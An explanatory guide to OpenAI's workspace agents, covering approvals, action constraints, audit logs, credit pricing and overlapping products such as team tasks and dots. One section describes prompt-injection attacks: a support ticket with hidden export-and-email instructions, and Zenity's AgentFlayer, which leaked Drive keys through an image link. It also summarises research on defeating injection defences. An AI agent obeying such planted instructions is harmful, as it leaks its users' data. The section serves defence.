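Approval would not have protected the closure plan, because the agent only read the file and answered a question. It would also do little to stop a colleague from misusing the head of sales's account. OpenAI describes approvals as requests to end users, so whoever asked for the email may also be the one who approves it, even though it goes out under her name. Frequent requests also weaken the safeguard, because someone who approves 30 harmless actions in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely.

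A builder can switch off user confirmation for an agent where the app allows it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that for external write actions, "ChatGPT requires user confirmation before execution", but this describes ChatGPT's general controls. A security team reviewing an agent should check that agent's settings instead of relying on the general statement.

### When nobody is there to approve

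A scheduled run may need approval when the analyst is unavailable. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a task pauses until the user reviews the action, but it covers a separate feature, the tasks that individuals schedule in ChatGPT. OpenAI's guidance for workspace agents is less complete.

OpenAI tells builders, in its tutorial on starting agents from another program, to have the agent request approval when a write action needs it. A run that needs approval may well get the API's "suspended" status, but OpenAI's definition of that status does not mention approvals. OpenAI also does not say in these guides who receives the request when another program starts the run, how long the request stays open, or whether the run fails if nobody answers.

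A team can see what happens when an approval request goes unanswered by scheduling a harmless test that needs approval and not responding. For real work, OpenAI recommends approving only low-risk writes automatically and requiring approval for sensitive ones until the team has reviewed the process with its business owner. It advises against using the API for high-impact work that lacks review, an audit trail or a way to undo mistakes. An agent that writes to customers over the weekend could save its emails as drafts for someone to send on Monday.

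### Constraints written in plain language

Builders often put limits in an agent's instructions. OpenAI's guide for new users says they can add guardrails by typing them into the conversation in the agent builder, which then changes the instructions. A sentence such as "never email anyone outside the company" can help, but the model has to interpret it correctly on every run. An **action constraint** is stronger because it limits the actions the agent can take in an app.

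To add a constraint, the builder opens the app's safety settings and describes the limit in plain language, such as "only send email to addresses at our company". ChatGPT turns the description into a rule, which the builder reviews and adds to the agent. OpenAI's examples include an agent that can send email only to one domain and one that can read only one Google Doc. The builder should read the generated rule carefully, because "our company" might include a subsidiary with its own domain, or contractors who have company addresses but should not see sales figures.

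Administrators have a similar control, called parameter constraints, that applies across the whole workspace. A parameter is one of the values in a request to an app, such as the recipient of an email or the name of a code repository. For a company called Acme, the pattern `^acme\/.*` would allow an app to fetch issues only from repositories whose names begin with "acme/". OpenAI says ChatGPT enforces these rules deterministically, so the limit does not depend on the model interpreting an instruction correctly. The model also receives the rule in advance, so it can explain why it cannot carry out a request and suggest an alternative that the rule allows.

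Both kinds of constraint check the agent's request but not the app's response. OpenAI gives the example of a builder who prevents an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent can still search for "northern office" and receive a message with "confidential" in its first line. Similarly, a rule about which file the agent may open might not stop a separate search action from returning text from other files. The head of sales would do better to turn off searching and allow the agent to open only the price list.

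A rule about recipients doesn't restrict what the agent sends them, so an agent limited to company addresses can still email the closure plan to all 40 salespeople. Action constraints also work only in supported apps.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

**Prompt injection** lets someone who isn't entitled to make requests of an agent influence what it does. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by putting commands in an email, web page or document that the agent will read.

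Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an employee asks ChatGPT to sort new support tickets and update customer records. One ticket contains hidden instructions to export the customer list and email it to an outside address. ChatGPT treats these instructions as part of the task, retrieves the list using the employee's own access and sends it. Each app receives a request from an account that has permission to make it.

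In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated a chain like this in an attack on ChatGPT that it called AgentFlayer. Its researchers hid instructions in a document. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the document, ChatGPT searched the user's Google Drive for secret keys and put them in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the researchers. The attack needed no email or other obvious write action, so a rule about email recipients would not have stopped it.

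A workspace agent with an agent-owned account could give an attacker access to more than one employee's files. An agent that answers every message in a Slack channel reads text from anyone who can post there. A scheduled agent may read a malicious document when nobody is watching.

### What OpenAI does about it

OpenAI describes several defences. It trains its models to prioritise instructions from OpenAI and developers over text in documents, using many artificial examples of disguised attacks. It blocks links to untrusted destinations, asks users to approve consequential actions and monitors apps for unusual activity. It also keeps login credentials out of the model's input, so an attacker cannot get a Drive password simply by injecting a request for it, but can still inject an instruction to use the Drive connection.

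OpenAI says its training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection but publishes no measurements in the whitepaper. That makes it hard to judge how many attempts a determined attacker would need. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide for administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk.

Organisations that want stricter protection can use Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as an optional setting that limits tools connecting to the web or outside services, so that an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Administrators can assign it through a role. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says administrators can still choose which apps to keep available, because some important work depends on apps. Unlike an ordinary role, a Lockdown Mode role can take away a capability that another role grants.

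According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off deep research and agent mode. Agent mode is an older ChatGPT feature, separate from workspace agents. OpenAI told users that data could still leak through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques. Since workspace agents do most of their work through apps, a company should test them under a Lockdown Mode role before relying on it for protection.

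### How well such defences have held

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's rules. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, revising each attempt after seeing how the last one had failed. They defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may therefore do poorly against someone who keeps trying.

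*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, caused an agent to break a rule, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. In further tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Where emails or support tickets are free to send, an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

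Restricting what an agent can do with untrusted text looks more promising than training a model to recognise every attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside material. It then tracks each piece of data and blocks transfers that its rules forbid. A hidden instruction in a ticket can still make a summary wrong, but it cannot add "email the customer list" to the plan. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and Slack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence.

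These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and none tested workspace agents. Newer models may resist attacks better, so the percentages do not predict how often an attack on one of OpenAI's agents would succeed. But attacks have continued. In June 2026, The Next Web noted that researchers had hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but give little indication of how often criminals use it.

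For companies, the most useful lesson from this research is to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Like CaMeL, OpenAI's action constraints can block a forbidden action even when an attacker has fooled the model. But they do not track where data came from, so they cannot distinguish a sales summary from a stolen customer list if both go to an approved address. A narrow service account helps by denying the agent access to the customer list.

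### What administrators can see afterwards

If the closure plan appears in Slack, the company will want to know how the agent found it and who else has asked similar questions. The run and user counts in the admin console could show that a sales agent suddenly has far more users than expected, but not why it gave a particular answer.

Enterprise and Edu customers can use the Compliance API to retrieve much more information from ChatGPT with their own software. According to OpenAI, the API provides each agent's full configuration, a log of every change to the agent and a trace of every run. An investigator could find out when the head of sales connected her Drive and whether someone later changed the approval settings.

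For continuous monitoring, OpenAI produces log files that customers can feed into their security systems. The logs include events in which the agent works out which app authorisation to use. OpenAI groups events into windows of about 10 minutes and aims to get 99% of events into a file within half an hour. Customers can therefore investigate a leak on the same day, but the logs will probably arrive too late to stop an email from being sent.

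Harmonic Security is more critical. It says that ChatGPT's compliance logs contain prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls, so the theft in its support-ticket example would be "invisible" in them. However, its guide is mainly about ChatGPT Work, and the claim does not match OpenAI's documentation for workspace agents, which lists app calls among the logged events. OpenAI's whitepaper also includes a sample log with one record of an employee's Google Drive search and another listing the titles and links of the documents returned. In the sales example, a record like the second would show the investigator the title of the closure plan.

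Harmonic Security sells products for monitoring how employees use AI, so it has a commercial interest in gaps like these, but its advice is sound. It tells companies to also collect logs from Drive, Slack and their other systems, and to treat connections that use a builder's own account as exceptions. OpenAI's documentation supports both recommendations. OpenAI warns that the available logs vary by app and product, and tells customers to confirm what each app records before relying on it. Its description of stored agent data also refers to "connector-call metadata", so a log may show that an agent contacted Drive without preserving everything Drive returned.

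Companies need to set up this monitoring in advance. OpenAI keeps the log files for 30 days, and customers that want a longer record have to download them continuously. If the head of sales learns in June that her agent has been revealing documents since March, the early logs will be gone unless the company saved its own copies.

Business customers cannot access the Compliance API or these log files. They also get workspace agents and apps switched on by default, so a small company may have several agents running before anyone has thought about whose accounts they use. Its administrator can ask each builder which apps use an agent-owned account and replace any personal accounts with service accounts, beginning with the agents in Slack.

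## What a run costs

Companies usually pay for office software by the **seat**, a fixed fee for each person with access, however much they use it. But an agent can run when nobody has the software open, and one run may need many times as much computing as another. OpenAI therefore charges for the tokens an agent uses as well as for seats, and for most customers it converts those tokens into credits.

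### What a seat includes

On the Business plan, a Standard seat costs $20 a month with annual billing and $25 with monthly billing, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. A Premium seat costs $100 or $125 and allows more use of Codex and ChatGPT Work. Companies pay for every seat they have bought, including unassigned ones. Workspaces created since 24 August 2026 can have at most 200 seats, so a company that needs more has to use Enterprise.

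Each Business seat includes an allowance for agent work, which workspace agents share with Codex, ChatGPT Work and the ChatGPT add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. When a member has used it up, further work draws on credits shared across the company. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes buying these credits as optional. A company that buys none pays only for its seats, but its members lose access to a feature once their allowance for it runs out.

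Enterprise and Edu customers on credits buy a shared pool of them in their contract, and all users draw on it from the start. Other Enterprise contracts instead charge in dollars for the tokens used, on top of seat fees. Anthropic's Enterprise plan is similar, with a seat fee that includes no usage.

### From free to metered

At launch, OpenAI planned to start charging credits for workspace agents on 6 May 2026, but it later moved the date to 6 July. This gave customers about ten weeks to build agents without paying for their runs, though at first they had little information for estimating future bills.

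By late June, OpenAI had published indicative rates for agents using GPT-5.5. Its rate card also listed a separate free preview for runs in Slack "until June 2026". That line was probably out of date, since it makes little sense to end the Slack preview in June if charging for runs in ChatGPT starts in July. Charging began on 6 July, according to OpenAI's release notes, and the current rate card lists no exception for Slack.

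OpenAI lowered its rates for GPT-5.6 in the rate card of 3 November and left them unchanged in the 1 December version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* lists the equivalent rates for contracts priced in dollars.

| Per million tokens | GPT-5.5, June | GPT-5.6, December | GPT-5.6, dollar contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 125 credits | 100 credits | $4.00 |
| Cached input | 12.5 credits | 10 credits | $0.40 |
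| Output | 750 credits | 500 credits | $20.00 |

OpenAI calls the price of GPT-5.6 in Codex and ChatGPT Work promotional and has guaranteed it only until 21 November. Workspace agents have the same rates, so a company budgeting for 2027 should allow for an increase.

### The price of one report

To calculate the cost of a run, OpenAI multiplies each kind of token by its own rate and adds the results:

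> credits = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

**Input** is everything the model reads. For the metrics reporter, that includes its instructions, the skill, whatever it opens in the workbook and any error messages from its own code. **Output** is everything the model writes, including its reasoning before answering, the program that draws the chart and the 150-word summary, which may be a small part of the total.

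**Cached input** is text the model processed recently and does not have to process from scratch. Agents use a lot of it because they call the model many times in one run. Each call includes the instructions and the work so far, so the model may receive the same columns of orders ten times before it finishes the report.

Suppose one Friday report uses 60,000 tokens of new input, 200,000 of cached input and 12,000 of output. At the current rates:

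- New input costs 60,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 100 = 6 credits.
- Cached input costs 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 10 = 2 credits.
- Output costs 12,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 500 = 6 credits.

The total is 14 credits. If OpenAI charged all the input at the full rate, the run would cost 32.

OpenAI says a typical run costs between 5 and 25 credits. It gave the same range in June, when this run would have cost 19 credits, so the range is only a rough guide.

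Converting credits into dollars is harder, because Enterprise customers negotiate their own rates. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns customers not to assume a generic conversion. The rate card for dollar contracts requires no conversion, and at its rates the same run costs 24 cents for new input, 8 cents for cached input and 24 cents for output, or 56 cents in all.

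| Schedule | Runs | Credits | Dollar contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Friday for a year | 52 | 728 | $29.12 |
| Every day for 30 days | 30 | 420 | $16.80 |
| Every hour for 30 days | 720 | 10,080 | $403.20 |

A daily report therefore costs a little less than a Standard seat, while an hourly report costs as much as 20 seats and would probably go unread.

Some runs incur other fees on dollar contracts. Web searches cost $10 per thousand, plus the tokens in the pages they return, so 20 searches for competitors' prices add 20 cents before token charges. Processing data in a chosen region adds 10%. When a single request to the model has more than 272,000 input tokens, the input rates double and the output rate rises by half. OpenAI exempts people who use Codex through ChatGPT from this surcharge but lists no exemption for workspace agents. The report would not trigger it, since its 260,000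 input tokens are spread over several requests, but an agent that reads long contracts might.

For a weekly report, the computing costs little compared with the analyst's time. If she costs her company $40 an hour, the 56 cents spent on a run would pay for about 50 seconds of her work. Ten minutes spent checking the totals costs roughly 12 times as much as the run. A company that chooses a weaker model to save money could easily lose those savings if the report takes longer to check.

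Ordinary chat can cost more than an agent run. Customers on credits pay 10 credits for each message to GPT-6 at medium reasoning effort or above, however long the answer. An employee who needs three messages to get a usable summary spends 30 credits, about twice the cost of the agent's run.

### Half the price in ChatGPT Work

The same tokens cost 7 credits in ChatGPT Work with GPT-6 Sol, a newer model with rates of 50, 5 and 250 credits. They cost 6.5 credits with GPT-6.2 Sol, which has a lower rate for cached input. The saving comes entirely from the choice of model, because GPT-5.6 costs the same in both products. But OpenAI lists prices for workspace agents only with GPT-5.6, so at published rates a team pays twice as much per token for an agent it can share in Slack.

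Moving the Friday report to ChatGPT Work might not halve its cost, because another model may use more tokens by reasoning for longer, writing more code or needing more attempts. ChatGPT Work may also send the model different instructions and tool descriptions, or reuse less of the earlier text from the cache. Its Ultra option uses maximum reasoning and may start additional agents, which use tokens of their own.

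OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol costs between 2 and 15 credits, but it says these figures come from coding and that costs in ChatGPT Work vary by task. To find out which way of producing the report uses fewer credits, the analyst would have to produce the same report both ways for a few weeks and compare.

### Why the bill is hard to forecast

A schedule fixes the number of runs but not how many credits each one uses. If a colleague renames a column, the agent may write a second program and read the workbook again. If a higher reasoning effort doubled the report's output, the cost of the run would rise from 14 credits to 20.

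In Slack, the number of runs is also uncertain. It depends partly on a single setting, which lets the builder choose whether the agent answers every message or only those that mention it. Suppose the sales team's channel gets 200 messages on a working day and each reply costs 5 credits, the bottom of OpenAI's typical range. An agent that answers every message would use 1,000 credits a day, or 22,000 in a month of 22 working days, which is $880 on a dollar contract. If it answers only when mentioned, and people mention it ten times a day, it would use 1,100 credits a month, or $44.

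Long threads probably cost more per answer than new ones, because the agent rereads the earlier messages each time. Much of that text may be cached at a lower price, but ten follow-up questions in one thread can still become expensive.

A bug in a program that starts the agent can also multiply the runs. If the order system sends a request with a new idempotency key every minute for 12 hours overnight, it could start 720 runs. At 14 credits each, they would use 10,080 credits, as much as an hourly report uses in a month.

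Business customers may not notice the cost during a trial. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business general FAQ* explains that members use their included allowance before any credits, so a workspace can show no credit usage while its agents are running. Charges may appear only when more colleagues start using the agent, or when the same people also start using Codex. A large task in ChatGPT Work on Thursday could leave an analyst with too little allowance for Friday's scheduled report if that run draws on her seat, which seems likely because the run acts as the person who created the schedule.

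Builders get little help with forecasting costs. The agent's analytics page, as OpenAI describes it, does not show credits. Since June, Enterprise administrators have been able to break down credit use by person, product and model, and to rank agents in the admin console. The analyst may need to ask one of them what her report costs.

### Limits that stop an agent, and alerts that don't

On Business plans, work stops when the credit allowance runs out unless the company buys more credits. Enterprise and Edu workspaces on credits have no limit on extra usage until an owner sets one, so their agents keep running and OpenAI bills the company under its contract. A runaway agent is therefore more likely to run up a large bill at a big company than at a small one.

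A Business owner can remove that protection by turning on automatic reload, which buys credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen minimum. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* describes an optional monthly limit on these purchases. If the owner leaves it blank, OpenAI can charge the company's card any number of times. Owners and administrators can also limit the credits each person or type of seat uses in a month, but there are no such limits by default. Buying a large stock of credits in advance is risky because they generally expire after 12 months and OpenAI rarely refunds them.

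Enterprise and Edu administrators can set a monthly limit for each person, a default for each group and a default for the whole workspace. OpenAI applies the personal limit first, then the highest limit among the person's groups, then the workspace default. The "No limit" option is confusing because setting it for a group gives members the workspace default, while setting it for extra usage after the shared pool runs out removes the cap.

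A limit also applies to credits a person has already used that month. If the analyst has used 600 credits by the 20th and an administrator gives her a limit of 500, she is already over it, and her next scheduled report may not run. To allow her another 100 credits, the administrator has to set the limit to 700.

A run that starts just under even a firm limit can end slightly above it, because OpenAI can't determine the cost of some tasks until they finish. Setting the limit on extra usage to zero blocks new requests once the pool is empty, but lets current ones finish. Alerts only tell selected people that spending has reached a threshold, so they are of little use overnight, when nobody may be awake to act on them.

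OpenAI's guide to these limits covers individual users but does not explain whose limit applies when a colleague calls a shared agent in Slack. If the run counts against the agent's owner, a popular agent could use up the owner's monthly credits. If it counts against whoever calls the agent, the cost is spread across 40 people and is harder to notice. A company can find out which applies by having someone other than the owner run the agent a few times and then checking both accounts.

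OpenAI's *Set Credit Guardrails Before Your ChatGPT Edu Rollout* (2026) advises universities to set alerts and limits before opening access, because usage can change quickly. A company could apply the same advice to a Slack agent by first having it respond only to mentions in one channel. It could then estimate the added usage by multiplying the first two weeks' credits by the number of channels it plans to add.

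### What buyers pay in practice

OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month, with wide variation. That would pay for about 180 to 360 of the metrics reporter's runs. The figure is useful for a software team but not much help to a sales department, whose agents may run once a week or answer questions all day. It also comes from the seller, and OpenAI gives no equivalent average for workspace agents on the same card.

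OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026) quotes one customer, Ryan Oksenhorn, a co-founder of the drone-delivery company Zipline. He said Zipline had asked OpenAI for "granular usage controls to keep spend predictable" as Codex spread beyond its engineers, but he gave no amounts. Zipline also wanted the usage data to find employees who had not yet adopted Codex and train them, which would presumably raise its bill.

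## How OpenAI's later products overlap with workspace agents

When OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026, they were the one obvious way for a sales team to have ChatGPT write a report every Friday and post it in Slack. By December the team could also use a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work, a team task or a dot. The options differ mainly in who looks after the work, what can start it and whose accounts it uses.

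| Product | Launch in 2026 | What it is | Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | 9 July | An agent that carries out longer tasks for one person | Yes |
| Shared and webhook-triggered tasks | 25 August | Recurring tasks that colleagues can copy or that an outside event can start | Yes |
| Team tasks | 29 September | Recurring tasks that a team maintains together | Not listed |
| @ChatGPT | 29 September | An organisation's assistant in Slack and Microsoft Teams | Not listed |
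| Dots | 29 September, on by default in Enterprise and Edu from 18 November | A personal agent that keeps working between conversations | Yes, if eligible |

OpenAI also offers Frontier, an enterprise agent-building platform launched in February 2026, and Presence, launched on 22 July. OpenAI's index of ChatGPT help articles, *ChatGPT*, listed no guide to either in mid-November, so an analyst choosing a product for the Friday report is unlikely to find them there.

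### ChatGPT Work and tasks that colleagues copy

ChatGPT Work does research, uses connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (release notes), a task in Work can run once, repeat on a schedule or watch for changes. The person who started it can follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions. OpenAI switched Work on by default for Enterprise and Edu customers in July.

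OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends ordinary chat for quick answers and Work for larger tasks that produce something a person can review, such as a spreadsheet or a "recurring update". The Friday report fits that description well, and three months earlier OpenAI had used almost the same job to advertise workspace agents.

An analyst who makes the report in Work doesn't need a builder, a directory listing or permission to publish. In September OpenAI released a Data plugin for Work and Codex, which analyses connected business data and can take in a team's own metric definitions. The weakness is that the task belongs to the analyst. She has been able to share it since 25 August, but according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, each recipient schedules "an independent copy" with their own apps and permissions.

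If she shares the task with eight regional managers, each manager's copy reads the workbook through that manager's own Drive account, so no report contains a file its recipient couldn't open. But if she later decides to exclude returned orders, her change presumably won't reach the copies, and the managers may arrive at a meeting with different totals. Independent copies therefore work better for personal briefings than for figures the whole team has to agree on.

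OpenAI also limits personal scheduled tasks to 10 active tasks on Business and Edu plans and 15 on Enterprise. That is plenty for a weekly report but could constrain an analyst who produces one for every region.

The August update also introduced tasks that start from a **webhook**, a message one service sends another when something happens. A task can respond to a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). For a Slack trigger, the user must add @ChatGPT to the channel. Enterprise and Edu administrators have to allow event-triggered tasks because OpenAI leaves them off by default.

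These triggers are narrower than a workspace agent's API channel. The company's order system can't call a Work task through an API, though it could post "this week's orders are complete" in a Slack channel that the task watches. Unlike a schedule, a Gmail trigger could let someone outside the company start a run by sending an email. The agent would also read that email, which would make prompt injection easier. Leaving the setting off until someone needs it seems right.

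### Team tasks and workspace connections

Team tasks come closest to the original purpose of workspace agents. A team in ChatGPT is a saved group of coworkers who can share plugins, documents called Pages, and whole Spaces, where people organise and edit Pages with ChatGPT. Team members can also maintain recurring tasks together. Authorised members review the results and edit the instructions, so OpenAI says that maintaining a task "doesn't depend on one person". OpenAI's example is a weekly update on a project's progress, blockers and next steps, which ChatGPT posts to an approved Slack channel.

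Workspace agents also have shared editing, but the owner of an agent in Slack handles its apps. A team task can instead get access through a **workspace connection**. An administrator sets up the connection to a company tool, and the team's owner enables it for the team, so teammates don't each have to connect an account. Joining a team does not expose anyone's private chats or personal app connections.

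This lets IT administrators, rather than the builder, choose a suitable account before anyone writes instructions, so the head of sales would not have needed to lend an agent her own Drive account. An agent whose account has too much access could still leak the closure plan.

OpenAI lists team tasks, teams and workspace connections as available only on the Enterprise plan. A university on the Edu plan can share copies of scheduled tasks, but it still needs a workspace agent if several people will maintain the same report.

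### One @ChatGPT, many agents

A workspace agent in Slack has its own handle and a particular job, while @ChatGPT is a general assistant for the organisation. Employees can message @ChatGPT directly or mention it in a channel where the organisation has enabled it, and ask it to summarise a discussion, answer a question or draft something. Administrators write its instructions and choose which company tools it connects to. Everyone in a shared conversation sees its replies.

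@ChatGPT also works in Microsoft Teams, but OpenAI describes only ChatGPT, Slack and the API as channels for workspace agents. Employees at a company that uses Teams can therefore call on @ChatGPT there, but not on a workspace agent like @sales-metrics.

For the sales team, @ChatGPT and a workspace agent are poor substitutes for each other. Someone who asks @ChatGPT why orders fell in the north may get a sensible answer from the company's files. But the answer may not account for the team's rule of leaving late regions out of its total, because that rule is in the report's instructions. Putting every department's rules into one set of instructions would make the assistant harder to maintain and probably less reliable. OpenAI announced @ChatGPT for Enterprise but not for Edu.

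### Dots

A dot is a personal agent that works toward goals set by its owner rather than handling single requests. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says a dot can keep working between conversations, using its own computer and the apps its owner connects. It starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner and learns from feedback. Each member of an Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace can create one.

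Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that owners can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to watch it work, and can contact the dot by message, call, Slack or Teams. With permission, a dot can also work on the owner's laptop, which a workspace agent can't.

The bigger difference is that a dot with no task looks through its owner's apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley described an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's dot found the unbilled work, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. A workspace agent would do this only if somebody had built it to look for unbilled work and scheduled it to run.

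During proactive research, a dot can read connected apps but can't send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must pass an automatic check, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. The read-only rule is sensible, but data can leak without an obvious write action, as it did in Zenity's attack. A dot that reads widely without being asked will also see more text that a stranger might have written.

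OpenAI released dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers first, on 29 September. Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare administrators could try them until 18 November, after which they became available by default unless the administrator opted out. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed that they were on by default in Enterprise. It did not mention Edu, but the help article does. An Enterprise administrator who ignored both launches would therefore have dots on and workspace agents still off.

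OpenAI also previewed specialist dots. An employer sets up each one for a single job, with its own identity and login credentials. OpenAI had tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing. They are closer to workspace agents than personal dots are, because their work doesn't depend on one employee's accounts. Customers start with pilots in which OpenAI engineers help define the agent's responsibilities, so for now specialist dots look expensive for simple tasks such as making a sales chart.

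### The Friday report, set up three ways

The analyst sets up most of a workspace agent herself, including its instructions, Drive connection, Slack handle and schedule. An engineer can have the order system trigger the run instead of the schedule, and colleagues can ask the agent questions under its report.

For a team task, an administrator first sets up approved connections to Drive and Slack, and the owner of the sales team in ChatGPT enables them. The analyst then writes the same instructions, picks the schedule and names the channel. If the company adds a sales territory while she is on holiday, a teammate edits the instructions. The task has no handle, so someone who asks a question under the report has to find the analyst or try @ChatGPT.

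With a dot, the analyst might explain that the sales channel needs a report every Friday, show it last week's report, and decide whether it may post without asking her. On Thursday, the dot could notice that the north hasn't filed its figures and draft a reminder. The other arrangements would do that only if someone had planned for it. But the dot uses her accounts and has learned her preferences, and her colleagues have no shared draft to edit if she is ill.

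| | Workspace agent | Team task | Personal dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks after it | An owner and invited editors | Authorised teammates | The person it belongs to |
| What can start work | A person, a schedule, a Slack message or another program | A schedule or a supported trigger | Its owner's goals and messages, or its own initiative |
| Whose access it uses | Each user's account or a shared one, as the builder chooses | Approved company connections | Apps its owner has connected |
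| If the analyst is away | Editors can change instructions, but not the apps of an agent in Slack | Teammates can change instructions | The report depends on her arrangements |
| Plans | Business, Enterprise and Edu | Enterprise | Business, and eligible Enterprise and Edu |

An Enterprise team that only wants a report in a channel would probably do best with a team task, which takes the analyst less work to set up and keeps running when she is away. A workspace agent is worth the extra work when another program has to start the run, or when people want to question the agent that wrote the report. A dot would be most useful for supporting work, such as chasing late figures and preparing the analyst for questions, while another tool produces the shared report.

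Combining these products is convenient, but a company could end up with two Friday reports whose totals differ slightly. OpenAI's settings don't show managers which report the team considers official.

### From custom GPTs to plugins

In April, OpenAI promised to make it easy to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents. On 11 September, it announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs and would help people move to plugins instead.

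The two destinations differ because a plugin, unlike a workspace agent, needs something else to run it. OpenAI says that both Chat and Work can use plugins and that teams can share them. The metrics reporter's rules could therefore go into a plugin, while a scheduled task sets the timing.

For many GPTs, a plugin is a more natural replacement than a workspace agent. The personnel department's handbook GPT, for example, answers questions about parental leave when employees ask and doesn't need to run on a schedule. Also, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the retirement affects every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI never offered workspace agents on personal accounts. Agents could not have replaced everyone's GPTs without a much wider launch. This may explain the change, but it is an inference from the products, and OpenAI has not given this explanation itself.

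Personal accounts lost the ability to create GPTs before the announcement. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quotes a help article to that effect on 18 August. Organisations could still create them then.

The schedule for Enterprise then slipped. Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, recorded an early schedule with the migration tool arriving on 17 September and creation of new GPTs ending on 25 September. OpenAI later moved the tool to 22 September and ended creation of new GPTs in affected workspaces on 26 October. The main retirement date remained 11 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reviewed OpenAI's FAQ on 7 December and still gave that date in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*.

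Workspaces with an approved deferral have longer, as do those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. In late October, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gave 11 February 2027 for both groups. Januschewsky, citing OpenAI, gives 28 February for approved deferrals. OpenAI may have extended the date in between, but administrators should rely on the notice in their own workspace. OpenAI has told Edu customers to follow their workspace notices too, and its published Enterprise dates may not apply to them.

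Migrating a GPT takes a few clicks. Januschewsky reports that instructions, knowledge files and connected apps carry over from the last published version, but custom actions, the choice of model and sharing settings do not. The original GPT becomes read-only after migration, so OpenAI advises people to finish essential edits first.

For the personnel department, this means the handbook and instructions should transfer intact, but the new plugin starts out private. Blanco (2026) warns in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that if nobody shares it, staff who open the old link after the GPT is retired will reach a page they can't access. If the GPT also used a custom action to look up remaining holiday, someone has to rebuild that connection. Once the company has access to the tool, the creator or a workspace administrator can migrate a GPT, but only a workspace owner can retrieve the full list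 of GPTs needed to move them in bulk.

Administrators get finer control over the replacement. Since October, Enterprise and Edu customers that use role-based access control have been able to make a plugin available to a role, install it automatically or disable it. Access to the apps inside a plugin is a separate setting, so a plugin can appear in a member's list but lack the Drive connection it needs.

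Some users have found the move difficult. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread titled "OpenAI's Custom GPT -> plugin migration raises access concerns" had 44 replies and 2,939 views by mid-October. A smaller thread in November included a complaint that the tool for making plugins had no way to delete a skill or file. People rarely start threads about successful migrations, so these can't be used to estimate the failure rate, but they are a good reason to test a migrated GPT before rolling it out to a large group of employees.

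### Whether workspace agents have a successor

OpenAI appears to have announced neither a retirement date nor a successor for workspace agents. On 22 November, its main help article on them still explained how to create new agents and included no warning about their future. OpenAI had updated the article about 30 days earlier, some three weeks after team tasks launched. By comparison, its article on managing GPTs opens with the retirement notice.

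The index of help articles also suggests that OpenAI was not retiring workspace agents. In mid-November it still listed two guides to using them in Slack, and it had retirement notices for the Atlas browser and group chats but none for workspace agents. The rate card of 1 December still gave a price for running them.

OpenAI's attention seems to have moved away from workspace agents. Its Enterprise and Edu release notes from August to late October cover Work, plugins, team tasks and @ChatGPT, but not workspace agents. OpenAI has brought several GPT-6 models to Work, while its published prices for workspace agents cover only GPT-5.6. Team tasks now do the job that OpenAI once demonstrated with the Weekly Metrics Reporter, and give the team more control over it.

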